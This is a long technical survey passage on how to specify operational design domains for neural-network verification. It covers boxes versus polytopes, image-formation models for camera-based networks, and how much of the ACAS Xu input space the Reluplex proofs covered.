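Werner and Christensen of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) chose a simpler table for their definition language. Each row places an attribute in the taxonomy, gives its values and unit, and marks the values as included or excluded. For a machine-learning component, two further columns record the distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them. Each included value is included in combination with all the included values of the other attributes, so the numerical rows together define a box.

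Werner and Christensen acknowledge that their table cannot express conditions that involve several parameters at once or time. For example, flight rules may restrict the ranges of other parameters, but the table can hold only the combined ranges. A developer who entered the rain-and-speed ODD would have to write "0 to 50" and "0 to 130", which would declare the whole box of 6,500.

Dependencies also arise when a developer merges two ODDs. In an example from ASAM, one ODD covers highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and another covers urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. The merged ODD keeps each speed limit with its road type and allows rain only on urban roads, because merging the speed, road and weather ranges separately would allow driving at 130 km/h on urban roads in rain.

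### One box, several boxes or a polytope

A box is the easiest set to verify, because interval arithmetic needs only one range for each input. Suppose a toy network receives r and v and computes the score

s = 160 − r − v,

and the property is s > 0. On the box around S, the lowest score is 160 − 50 − 130 = −20, so the property fails. The verifier might return r = 50 and v = 130 as a counterexample. For this ODD it is a false alarm, because the system may not drive at 130 km/h in such rain.

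Splitting S into its two rectangles removes the false alarm:

1. For r from 0 to 10 and v from 0 to 130, s lies in [20, 160].
2. For r from 10 to 50 and v from 0 to 60, s lies in [50, 150].

The score is positive on both boxes, so the property holds throughout S. The boxes can share the edge at r = 10 because all the speeds on that edge are permitted.

It makes sense to try the enclosing box before splitting. If the property holds there, it also holds on S, and the developer needs only one proof. If it fails at a point in S, such as 5 mm/h and 120 km/h, the failure is real. If the counterexample lies outside S, the developer still doesn't know whether the property holds on S, because the verifier may have stopped before finding another counterexample inside. Splitting is worthwhile only in this last case.

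If an ODD has ten rules like the one for rain and speed, each for a different pair of attributes, splitting all of them produces 2^10 = 1,024 boxes. At a minute per box, the checks take about 17 hours. Smaller boxes are often quicker to verify. Many verifiers split hard problems anyway, but a verifier given only the enclosing box cannot exclude the parts that lie outside the ODD.

Some verifiers also accept a polytope, which is a convex region with flat faces, written as a list of linear inequalities. No polytope is identical to S. The points (10, 130) and (50, 60) belong to S, but the point halfway between them, (30, 95), does not, and a convex region always contains the whole line between any two of its points. The smallest polytope around S is the enclosing box with one corner cut off by the inequality

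1.75r + v ≤ 147.5.

The polytope has an area of 5,100, of which 27 per cent lies outside the ODD. The lowest score on the polytope is 20, at (10, 130), so one check on it is enough for the toy network.

For other dependencies, a polytope is exact. In the earlier aviation example, the permitted combinations of altitude and temperature form a slanting band with straight edges, which two inequalities and the altitude range describe exactly. A single box around the band has 62 per cent of its area outside the permitted set. Ten boxes, one for each kilometre of altitude, reduce this share to 14 per cent, and a hundred boxes reduce it to 1.6 per cent. If a rule has a curved boundary, such as a following distance that grows with the square of the speed, both boxes and polytopes can only approximate it.

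A developer could also avoid false alarms by choosing a box inside S. The largest such box allows speeds up to 60 km/h in any rain up to 50 mm/h, and its area of 3,000 is 81 per cent of S. A proof on this box is valid, but it leaves out all driving above 60 km/h, which is most of the driving a motorway system is meant to do.

### From conditions to network inputs

The toy example treats the true rain intensity as an input, but a real network would receive a measurement. Suppose the rain gauge can be wrong by up to 2 mm/h in either direction and never reads below zero, and the speed measurement is exact. The car may drive at 130 km/h when the true rain intensity is 10 mm/h, but the gauge could then read 12 mm/h. The declared domain therefore has to include readings of up to 12 mm/h at 130 km/h, and of up to 52 mm/h at 60 km/h. Its area grows from 3,700 to 3,960.

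Developers often rescale inputs before the network receives them, and rounding the rescaled limits can leave part of the ODD outside the proof. For example, dividing speed by 130 turns the limit of 60 km/h into 0.4615... If someone rounds this down to 0.46, the proof no longer covers speeds between 59.8 and 60 km/h. To cover the whole ODD, developers have to round upper limits up and lower limits down.

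Finding the right input for an attribute can take work too. Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a modelling tool from DLR in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. The user builds a tree of everything in the operating environment, with a range for each attribute, and then selects narrower ranges as the ODD. The tool exports these ranges as YAML, a plain-text format readable by both people and programs, and a second program turns the file into a run-time monitor. The model uses abstract names, such as "flight altitude" under "drone state", which may not match an autopilot's log files one to one. If they don't, a developer has to supply the mapping.

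Torens and colleagues defined ODDs for two detection networks.

| Attribute | Drone that detects people at a landing spot | Simulated aircraft that detects other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 20 to 50 m | 10,000 to 15,000 ft |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | 300 to 430 mph |
| Pitch angle | −10° to 10° | −10° to 10° |
| Roll angle | −10° to 10° | −10° to 10° |

Each ODD is a box in four dimensions, but neither box can serve as a precondition because both networks take images as input. Altitude matters because people look too small in images taken from above 50 metres and too large in images taken from below 20 metres. A verifier would need a function that turns altitude, speed and angles into pixel values. Torens and colleagues also mention time of day and image brightness as properties of the drone's ODD, but give no ranges for them.

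The sensor column in Werner and Christensen's tables helps identify attributes that no input measures. Their ODD for a vertical collision-avoidance network lists no sensor for ten of its sixteen attributes. One is the relative altitude of the two aircraft, which software can calculate from their reported positions. Others, such as the flight rules and the pilot's reaction time, are facts about the operation that the network never receives. They still belong in the ODD because they influence which data the developer should collect and which advisory is best.

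A precondition cannot restrict an attribute that is not an input. The toy network receives no information about tunnels, so the proof that its score is positive holds inside a tunnel as well as outside. The proof does not show that the score is a sound basis for driving in a tunnel, so another component, such as a map, has to keep the system out. Even that may be impossible for some attributes. Torens and colleagues point out that "cobblestone" is easy to write into an ODD, but a sensor may have difficulty telling cobblestones from concrete.

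### Checking the constraints with a solver

Once an ODD is written as a logical formula, a solver can check it before anyone verifies a network. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODDs from YAML into SMT-LIB, the standard input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Its example is a parking assistant that supports parking areas longer than 12 metres on a curve. The ODD excludes areas that have puddles or snow and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Given a snow-covered area of 13 metres on the shoulder, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that the situation is outside the ODD.

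The tool can also test whether any situation satisfies a given ODD, which would expose an empty domain, such as the one that swapped bounds produce. Neither check involves a network. Rafie and colleagues compared their translators' output with the expected text in 145 tests. They also checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

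Automatic translation can still alter a constraint. In the parking example, the ODD requires a length of more than 12 metres. The generated formula omits the unit and declares the length as a whole number, so it cannot represent a length of 12.5 metres, which meets the original condition.

A consistency check also does not reveal a wrong limit. The OpenODD concept paper defines the condition "too cold" as below 20 degrees Celsius in one of its two notations and below −20 in the other. Each version is consistent, so a solver would accept either, and a person who knows the intended meaning has to notice the missing minus sign.

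### Vague terms

Different authors also define the same word with different numbers. An example in the concept paper defines light rain as a rate below 5 mm/h with droplets smaller than 1 mm. Elsewhere, ASAM cites an industry lexicon that sets the limit at 2.5 mm/h, and Torens and colleagues quote a rule that sets it at 2 mm/h. Rain of 3 mm/h with droplets that small is therefore light only under the first definition. A developer who does not know which definition the ODD's author intended can verify the network for rates up to 5 mm/h, which covers all three, but this wider range may contain a failure that lies outside the narrower ones.

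"Light fog" has the same problem. A developer could replace it with a visibility of at least 500 metres, for example, but would then need a way to measure visibility from the car. ASAM gives an example in which heavy fog lowers the maximum speed from 80 to 40 km/h, but notes that heavy fog must be well defined.

A common file format does not supply these definitions. In April 2025, ASAM released OpenODD 1.0.0, a data model for taxonomies and for rules that include or exclude conditions, with instructions for writing them in YAML, in tables or in a language for test scenarios (ASAM, 2025). Iggulden (2026) reports in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* that Andreas Richter of Volkswagen, which uses OpenODD for its automated-driving business, called the format "taxonomy-agnostic" and asked for definitions that people and machines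 can read without ambiguity. Because the format works with any taxonomy, whoever supplies the taxonomy still has to set the number at which light rain ends.

Vague attributes also make it hard to tell whether a data set represents an ODD. In *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, Barzamini and colleagues (2025) present FODSE, a partly automated method that uses AI models and retrieved documents to expand a brief attribute into a structured specification. It then checks whether a data set contains what the specification describes. On two widely used driving data sets, its accuracy reached 96.8 per cent for an extended set of lane markings and 97.8 per cent for types of road user. Experts who assessed it agreed that it reduced ambiguity.

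These figures measure how well FODSE recognises categories in data, which helps a developer find gaps in a training or test set. They do not provide limits for a precondition. Even at the best accuracy, about two labels in a hundred are wrong, so a developer could not use the labels alone to guarantee that every image of a certain kind lies in the declared domain.

### Attributes missing from the taxonomy

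Precise limits do not help with a condition missing from the taxonomy. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive and proposes two default rules. Under a restrictive definition, anything the ODD does not mention is outside it. Under a permissive definition, anything in the taxonomy that the ODD does not mention is inside it.

The choice between a restrictive and a permissive ODD matters when the taxonomy grows. Suppose the taxonomy divides rainfall into low, medium, heavy and thunderstorm, and someone later adds "cloudburst". A permissive ODD then includes cloudbursts automatically, even if nobody has tested the system in one, while a restrictive ODD excludes them until its author decides otherwise. ASAM leans towards the restrictive rule, but advises authors to give explicit ranges for numerical attributes under either rule. Without a range for lane width, for example, a permissive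 ODD would allow a car of ordinary size to use a lane 1.5 metres wide.

Werner and Christensen instead assume that an attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system. They require developers to validate that assumption, which is difficult for an attribute that nobody has thought of.

None of these conventions adds a constraint that a verifier can use, because an unnamed attribute has no variable to constrain. For example, if the taxonomy omits the spray that lorries throw up from a wet road, spray is a novelty in EASA's sense, like the snow on the runway markings. Spray does not affect the proof for the toy network, which receives the same two numbers either way, but it changes the image that a camera-based network receives.

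## How can operating conditions be turned into a set of camera images?

A range for distance or sun height does not limit the value of any single pixel. To write a precondition for a camera-based network, a developer therefore needs a function from conditions to images, known as an image-formation model. Write g(c, z) for the image recorded under condition c, where z stands for anything else that affects the picture, such as worn runway markings, and varies within a set Z. If sensor noise n changes each pixel by at most ν, the declared domain for an ODD O is

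D = { g(c, z) + n : c in O, z in Z, |n_i| ≤ ν for every pixel i }.

If a verifier can process g, the developer can place g in front of the network f and verify the joined function f(g(c, z)), whose inputs are a few physical quantities instead of thousands of pixels. Including noise would add one input per pixel, and the studies of joined networks described below leave it out. Joining g to f also lets the developer state postconditions that cannot be expressed using pixels alone. For example, "the estimated distance is within 2 metres of the true distance" refers to the true distance, which is an input to g.

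The proof applies to the real camera only if g is faithful, meaning that every image the camera could record under c lies within ν of g(c, z) for some z in Z.

### Altering a real photograph

The simplest image-formation model starts from one photograph and applies a formula with a few parameters. For example, a two-pixel camera might record dark asphalt and a bright line as x* = (0.2, 0.8). A network computes the score s = x2 − x1 − 0.5, and the property is s > 0. If the brightness changes by b, the image becomes (0.2 + b, 0.8 + b), and the score is 0.1 for every b. The property therefore holds for all b from −0.1 to 0.1. It fails on the ball of radius 0.1 around x*, because that ball includes the image (0.3, 0.7), whose score is −0.1. With noise of up to ν on each pixel, the lowest score is 0.1 − 2ν, so the property holds if ν is below 0.05.

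Plain interval arithmetic would miss this proof because it treats the two pixels as independent. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a verification tool that preserves the dependence between them. It represents a set of images as a starting image plus weighted copies of other images, with linear constraints on the weights. Here the starting image is (0.2, 0.8), and the only other image is (1, 1), with a weight between −0.1 and 0.1. Blur fits the same format if a developer models it as a blend of the photograph with a blurred copy. Rotation does not, because the pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, so a verifier has to enclose the rotated images in a larger set. The tool also handles video, as a stack of frames. For networks too large for exact analysis, it offers a sampling method that gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

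A proof of this kind covers only the variations of one photograph that the formula can produce. If fog reduced the difference between the two pixels from 0.6 to 0.48, the score would be −0.02, but the brightness formula never produces that image. Formulas also change the picture rather than the scene, so darkening a photograph taken at noon does not lengthen the shadows or switch on any headlights. It is hard to find a simple formula for falling snow.

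### Calculating the image from geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, needed no photograph. They verified a network that lands an aircraft, and derived g from the geometry of an ideal pinhole camera:

1. The runway consists of two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long.
2. The aircraft's position and pitch determine where the ends of each line appear in the image.
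3. A pixel is 1 if a line crosses one of its four sides, and 0 otherwise.

The second step divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoided the division by describing the aircraft's state with the image coordinates of the line's endpoints. The third step then needs only sums and sign comparisons, which ReLU neurons can compute exactly. This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or 17,408 neurons per line for a 16-by-16-pixel image. The camera's dimensions fix all the weights, so this part of the joined network needs no training.

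The drawback is that the verifier works on boxes of image coordinates instead of boxes of altitudes and distances. A range of altitudes and distances in an ODD becomes a curved region in image coordinates, which the developer has to cover with boxes.

The landing controller had two layers of 128 neurons. The simulated aircraft started lined up with the runway and flew at a constant 25 metres per second, and the property to be verified was that the aircraft never entered a specified unsafe region. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the state space into 4,096 cubes. They reported that the controller was safe and that checking a cube took 76 seconds on average. They give running times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500. At the average rate, checking all 4,096 would take about 86 hours.

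This g is exact within its assumptions, unlike the learned models below, but those assumptions are severe. The image contains only two white lines on a black background, without noise, shadows or a horizon, and fog would not change it. The paper lists the missing noise and the extra computation needed for more pixels as limitations.

### Learning the images from examples

A developer can also train a second network to produce the images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The network being verified uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A simple formula turns both estimates into a steering angle.

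They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) for g, which is two networks trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two "latent" numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

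To make verification feasible, Katz and colleagues used small images and a small generator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes how the images were reduced from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. Katz and colleagues also trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate their first one and replace it.

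They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of possible steering angles in each. The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near an edge where the aircraft points outwards.

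The generator often produced flawed images when its two latent numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1, so the team narrowed the declared domain by restricting both to between −0.8 and 0.8. By the team's own measure of image quality, this lost little. But the latent numbers have no units, so nobody can tell which runway conditions the restriction removed.

Generators can also help verify classifiers. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, who verified a face classifier along line segments between a generator's latent inputs to check whether turning the head changed the result.

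In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained generators that alter an image, for example by adding fog. Eight latent numbers control the alteration, and a bound δ limits their size. The classifiers were small, and the one for handwritten digits had 192 hidden neurons. For each kind of change, the team counted how many of 100 correctly classified test images they could prove robust within 20 minutes each.

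| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Blur | Digits | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Rotation | Digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Brightness | Small colour photographs | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog | Small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare with each other or with an ODD because δ does not measure degrees of rotation or metres of visibility. The rotation generator was trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees, but how far δ = 0.1 turns a digit depends on the digit and the generator. A program added the fog to the training photographs, so it is less real than the paper's title suggests.

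A further experiment shows that proofs can reveal differences between classifiers that test accuracy does not. Two digit classifiers had almost the same accuracy on slanted digits from the generator, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent. At δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could prove robustness for 37 per cent of the test images with the first and 74 per cent with the second. A classifier trained to handle slanted digits reached 87 per cent.

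### Restricting a proof to plausible images

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to imitate a whole data set. Its only inputs are latent variables, whereas the models described so far start from a condition or a photograph. Connecting the generator to a classifier limits verification to images that resemble the training data.

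They tested 20 properties of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. One is that whenever the network answers "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". When the tools searched all possible pixel values, they found counterexamples that looked like random noise. When the generator supplied the network's inputs, many counterexamples looked like boots, trousers or sandals, which a developer can learn more from. The verifiers proved none of the properties without the generator, but one verifier returned 25 proofs with it in five runs over the 20 properties.

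How much such a proof covers depends on the generator. The one in this experiment had 24 hidden neurons and two latent numbers, and its images form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values. Almost any real photograph of a shoe will lie at least slightly off that surface. A cruder generator can therefore make a proof easier by shrinking D.

The latent numbers also need limits. In these models they follow a normal distribution, which is unbounded, and *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) warns that a worst-case analysis of such a model is likely to be meaningless because the model can produce garbage. Toledo and colleagues limited each latent number to within three standard deviations of the mean, which for two latent numbers includes 99.5 per cent of the generator's own distribution. With more latent numbers, the same limits include a smaller share, falling to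 about 25 per cent for 512.

*VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model, a generator that also gives the probability density of each image it produces. This lets a developer define D by how typical an image is. In one experiment, D contained the least typical 10 per cent of digit images, excluding the least typical 1 per cent, and the property to be verified was that the classifier has low confidence on them.

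Models of this kind separate plausible images from noise, but they have no input for fog or distance. If the training photographs include only a few foggy scenes, the model may classify foggy images as implausible even though the ODD includes fog.

### The scale reached by 2026

Toledo and colleagues also tried a drone's vision network with over 475,000 neurons and images of 200 by 200 pixels. The verifiers could not handle it, so the team could only search for counterexamples. No published proof yet covers a network of that size with a learned camera model in front, but the problems solved have become larger.

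The largest recent results concern emergency braking. As a car approaches a stationary obstacle, one network estimates the distance from a camera image 20 times a second, and a second network sets the brakes. The property to verify is that the car stops before the obstacle. Cai and colleagues introduced the benchmark, which uses 32-by-32-pixel images from a driving simulator and divides distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) completed the greyscale version and most of a colour version.

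| Image-formation model | Verified by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The cells with a crash are weak evidence about the vision network, because in roughly 32 per cent of the combinations of distance and speed, no controller could stop in time. Full braking decelerates this car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second.

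In the greyscale version every cell has a verdict, but the verdicts cover only a narrow set of images. The GAN has four latent numbers without physical meaning, and each varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. Its images also resemble the simulator's only loosely, scoring 0.449 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built a small "world model", a generator whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. It scored 0.823 on the same scale, against 0.489 for an earlier colour GAN with 130 times as many parameters. Its declared domain resembles part of an ODD, with ranges for distance, speed and sun height. In the proof, the sun's height can jump at every step, so the proof covers more image sequences than a real drive could produce. By contrast, a 2025 world model by Geng and colleagues renders a single image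 for each state, so it cannot represent changes in light.

Akinwande and colleagues made the benchmark's distance estimator easier to verify but less accurate. The original estimator uses attention, which verifiers handle poorly, so they replaced it with a simpler network. In ten GPU-hours, they could prove 120 cells with the simpler network and ten with an attention network of the original size. The simpler network's distance estimates were off by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the attention network.

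They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved colour cells and estimated that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and an image from a one-megapixel colour camera contains about a thousand times as many.

### Real images that the model cannot produce

An image-formation model may produce images that no camera would record, which can cause false alarms. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can inspect the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. The image-formation model may also fail to produce images that a camera does record. The proof does not cover those images, and nothing in the verifier's output shows that they are missing.

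For a proof, the second error is the more serious one. Toledo and colleagues state that, in conventional software, a proof can rely on a model of the environment only if the model includes at least every feasible input. Training a generator to resemble a set of examples does not ensure this. Katz and colleagues tried and rejected one generator that produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof using it would not have covered images with a dash in them. Other gaps are harder to anticipate. Albarghouthi mentions that minor vandalism can make a car's network miss a stop sign, and a generator trained on clean signs would be unlikely to produce a defaced one.

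One response is to measure how far real images lie from generated ones. If every real image lay within ε of some generated image, a developer could set ν to ε, and a proof on the enlarged domain would cover the real images too. In the two-pixel example, the proof would still hold with an error of up to 0.04 per pixel. Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image their generator could produce, and used the results to compare generators. They did not enlarge the domain by those distances, and distances measured on sample images do not bound the distances for images outside the sample.

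A theorem by Wong and Kolter applies to the type of generator that Wu and colleagues used. If the generator's average training error over the whole population of images is small enough, with high probability some latent setting within a known bound reproduces a real altered image to within a known distance. Wu and colleagues caution that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

Current errors are also large compared with the disturbances that networks usually withstand. The colour world model of Akinwande and colleagues has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of 255 brightness steps, and some pixels must be off by more. Letting every pixel vary independently by that much would probably make the braking property fail or prevent the verifier from reaching a result.

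In a conformance test, the developer runs the same network on generated and reference images and checks whether it behaves similarly. Comparing behaviour is more relevant than comparing pixels, because two images can differ in many pixels and still lead to the same steering angle. Katz and colleagues simulated taxiing from nine starting positions with each kind of image, and the paths looked similar. Akinwande and colleagues compared the distances that a network estimated from the two kinds of image. Such tests can expose a poor image model, but they do not show that the network would behave similarly in untested cases.

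In both studies, the reference images came from a simulator, so the tests measured how closely one computer model matches another. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their world model matches the camera it replaces, and they propose training on real camera data as a next step.

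## What did the verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks cover?

A network that takes physical measurements as inputs doesn't need an image-formation model. The best-known such networks come from research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is newer than the system required on large airliners. Since 2017, several teams have tried to verify these networks or close imitations of them, and their proofs cover very different sets of inputs.

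### Forty-five networks with five inputs

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes. For every situation on a grid, they calculated a score for each possible advisory, weighing the risk of a collision against the cost of unnecessary alerts. The scores fill a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks and needs less than 3 megabytes. (The first author, Guy Katz, is not the Katz who verified the taxiing aircraft.)

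Seven quantities determine an advisory. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), select one of the 45 networks. The other five are the inputs to that network.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
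| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

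Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took these ranges from the training data. The distance limit is ten nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), and the system advises "clear of conflict" for any intruder further away. The ranges form a five-dimensional box, and an engineer can write a global property for the whole box, as ISO/IEC suggests for collision avoidance.

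### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex is a verifier that extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function, and fixes the violations one at a time. If it has to fix the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Splitting on all 300 neurons could produce 2^300 cases, but in these experiments the splits were never nested close to 300 levels deep.

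Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The last column of the table gives the share of the five-dimensional box that meets each property's input constraints, calculated from the formal definitions in their appendix. The hours are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Verdicts, by network | Hours | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 | 0.02% |
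| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 | 0.02% |
| 3 | Intruder just ahead, flying towards the aircraft | A turn | 42 proved | 8 | Under 0.00001% |
| 4 | Intruder just ahead, flying away more slowly | A turn | 42 proved | 3 | 0 (one exact heading) |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 proved | 5 | Under 0.00001% |
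| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 | 0.05% |
| 7 | Any, with large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 timed out | – | 100% |
| 8 | Intruder behind on a similar heading, with large vertical separation | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 refuted | 11 | 0.11% |
| 9 | Slow intruder nearby, after a "weak right" | Strong left | 1 proved | 28 | Under 0.00001% |
| 10 | Intruder far away, both aircraft fast | "Clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 6 | 0.003% |

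Counting each network separately, 130 of the 171 checks ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable, so the property was not needed. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank "clear of conflict" last even for a distant intruder. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a fault. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

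Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. Around one of them, Reluplex found an input that produced a different advisory within a radius of 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks. Their implementation used floating-point arithmetic, and they acknowledged that its safeguards against accumulated rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

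### How much of the box the proofs cover

The statement that Reluplex "verified ACAS Xu" can suggest that its proofs cover the whole operating envelope. Property 1 applies to all 45 networks and took more computing time than any other property in the runs that finished, so it is a fair test. It requires a distance of at least 55,948 feet, an own speed of at least 1,145 ft/s and an intruder speed of at most 60 ft/s, and leaves both angles free. As shares of the full ranges, these are

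distance: (60,760 − 55,948) / 60,760 = 0.0792

own speed: (1,200 − 1,145) / 1,100 = 0.05

intruder's speed: 60 / 1,200 = 0.05

and their product is 0.000198, or about 0.02 per cent of the box.

The percentage depends partly on the coordinates. Distant rings have more area than near ones, so measuring by ground area instead of distance raises the share to 0.038 per cent. With either measure, property 1 covers an extreme corner of the box. At 1,145 ft/s the drone flies faster than sound at sea level, while the intruder moves at no more than 66 km/h.

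The other proofs add little coverage. Even for the network with the most proved properties, the regions total at most 0.07 per cent of the box. Only property 7 spans the whole box, but it concerns a single network, and Reluplex timed out on it. Without claiming to have covered the envelope, Katz and colleagues concluded that the technique "holds much potential for verifying real-world DNNs". *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a framework for convolutional networks, still cites the ACAS Xu result in those terms.

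The short descriptions of the properties can also make them sound broader than they are. Property 6 is described as "if the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC" (clear of conflict). Its formal definition allows any pair of speeds but restricts the intruder's relative heading to a strip 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) wide next to the exactly opposite heading, so the proof does not cover a distant intruder crossing at right angles. The intruder must also be at least 40 degrees off the aircraft's nose.

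Property 3 covers a small but seemingly important region, in which an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft. It shows that the network's output is sensible there, but the advisory comes too late to help. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they are less than a second apart. In that time, a strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by at most 22 feet.

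In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, two members of the Reluplex team, similarly call all such properties "only sanity checks that ought to hold", because they do not guarantee safety over time.

### Comparing the networks with the table

One way to cover the whole envelope is to compare the networks with the table they replace. The final report of the MLEAP research project, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), states the goal for ACAS Xu as a model that can completely fit the lookup tables. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, aimed for this without requiring the networks to be perfect. Their method has four steps:

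1. Divide the input space into boxes along the grid lines of the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at its corners.
3. Use verifiers to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the box.
4. If the network's advisories are all on the table's list, use the network there. Otherwise, keep that part of the table on board as a fallback.

In flight, a checking module determines which box the aircraft is in and switches to the fallback where necessary. Every point in the divided space is then covered by either a proof or an entry from the original table. Damour and colleagues argue that this approach is better suited to certification than the ten Reluplex properties, which have no explicit link to the standard for collision avoidance.

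The full space contains about 36.8 billion boxes, far too many for the experiment. The experiment fixed the speeds at 438 ft/s for the aircraft and 414 ft/s for the intruder, and covered only cases where the two had already lost vertical separation. This left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. A fast, approximate verifier handled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact verifiers took between 48 and 63 hours for the rest, depending on the networks. At the same time per box, exact checks of the full space would take more than 600 years on the same equipment.

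Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds on the grounds that they are the worst case most of the time and that slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. This is not a proof, so the guarantee holds only for that pair of speeds. At those speeds, the fallback table for the 2017 networks took up 974 kilobytes, while the table for networks the team trained itself took up only about 4 kilobytes. At 24 bytes per box, the tables held roughly 40,000 and 170 boxes, respectively.

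Agreement with the table is also a weaker guarantee than safety. Near the boundary between two advisories, the corners of a box have different advisories, and the network may give any of them anywhere in the box. More importantly, the table itself allows some risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would lead to the same collisions.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

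Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories. The system issues one, the aircraft turns, the network's five inputs change, and a second later the system issues another. An open-loop property covers only one run of a network, so checking the whole encounter requires a closed-loop analysis, which needs a model of how both aircraft move.

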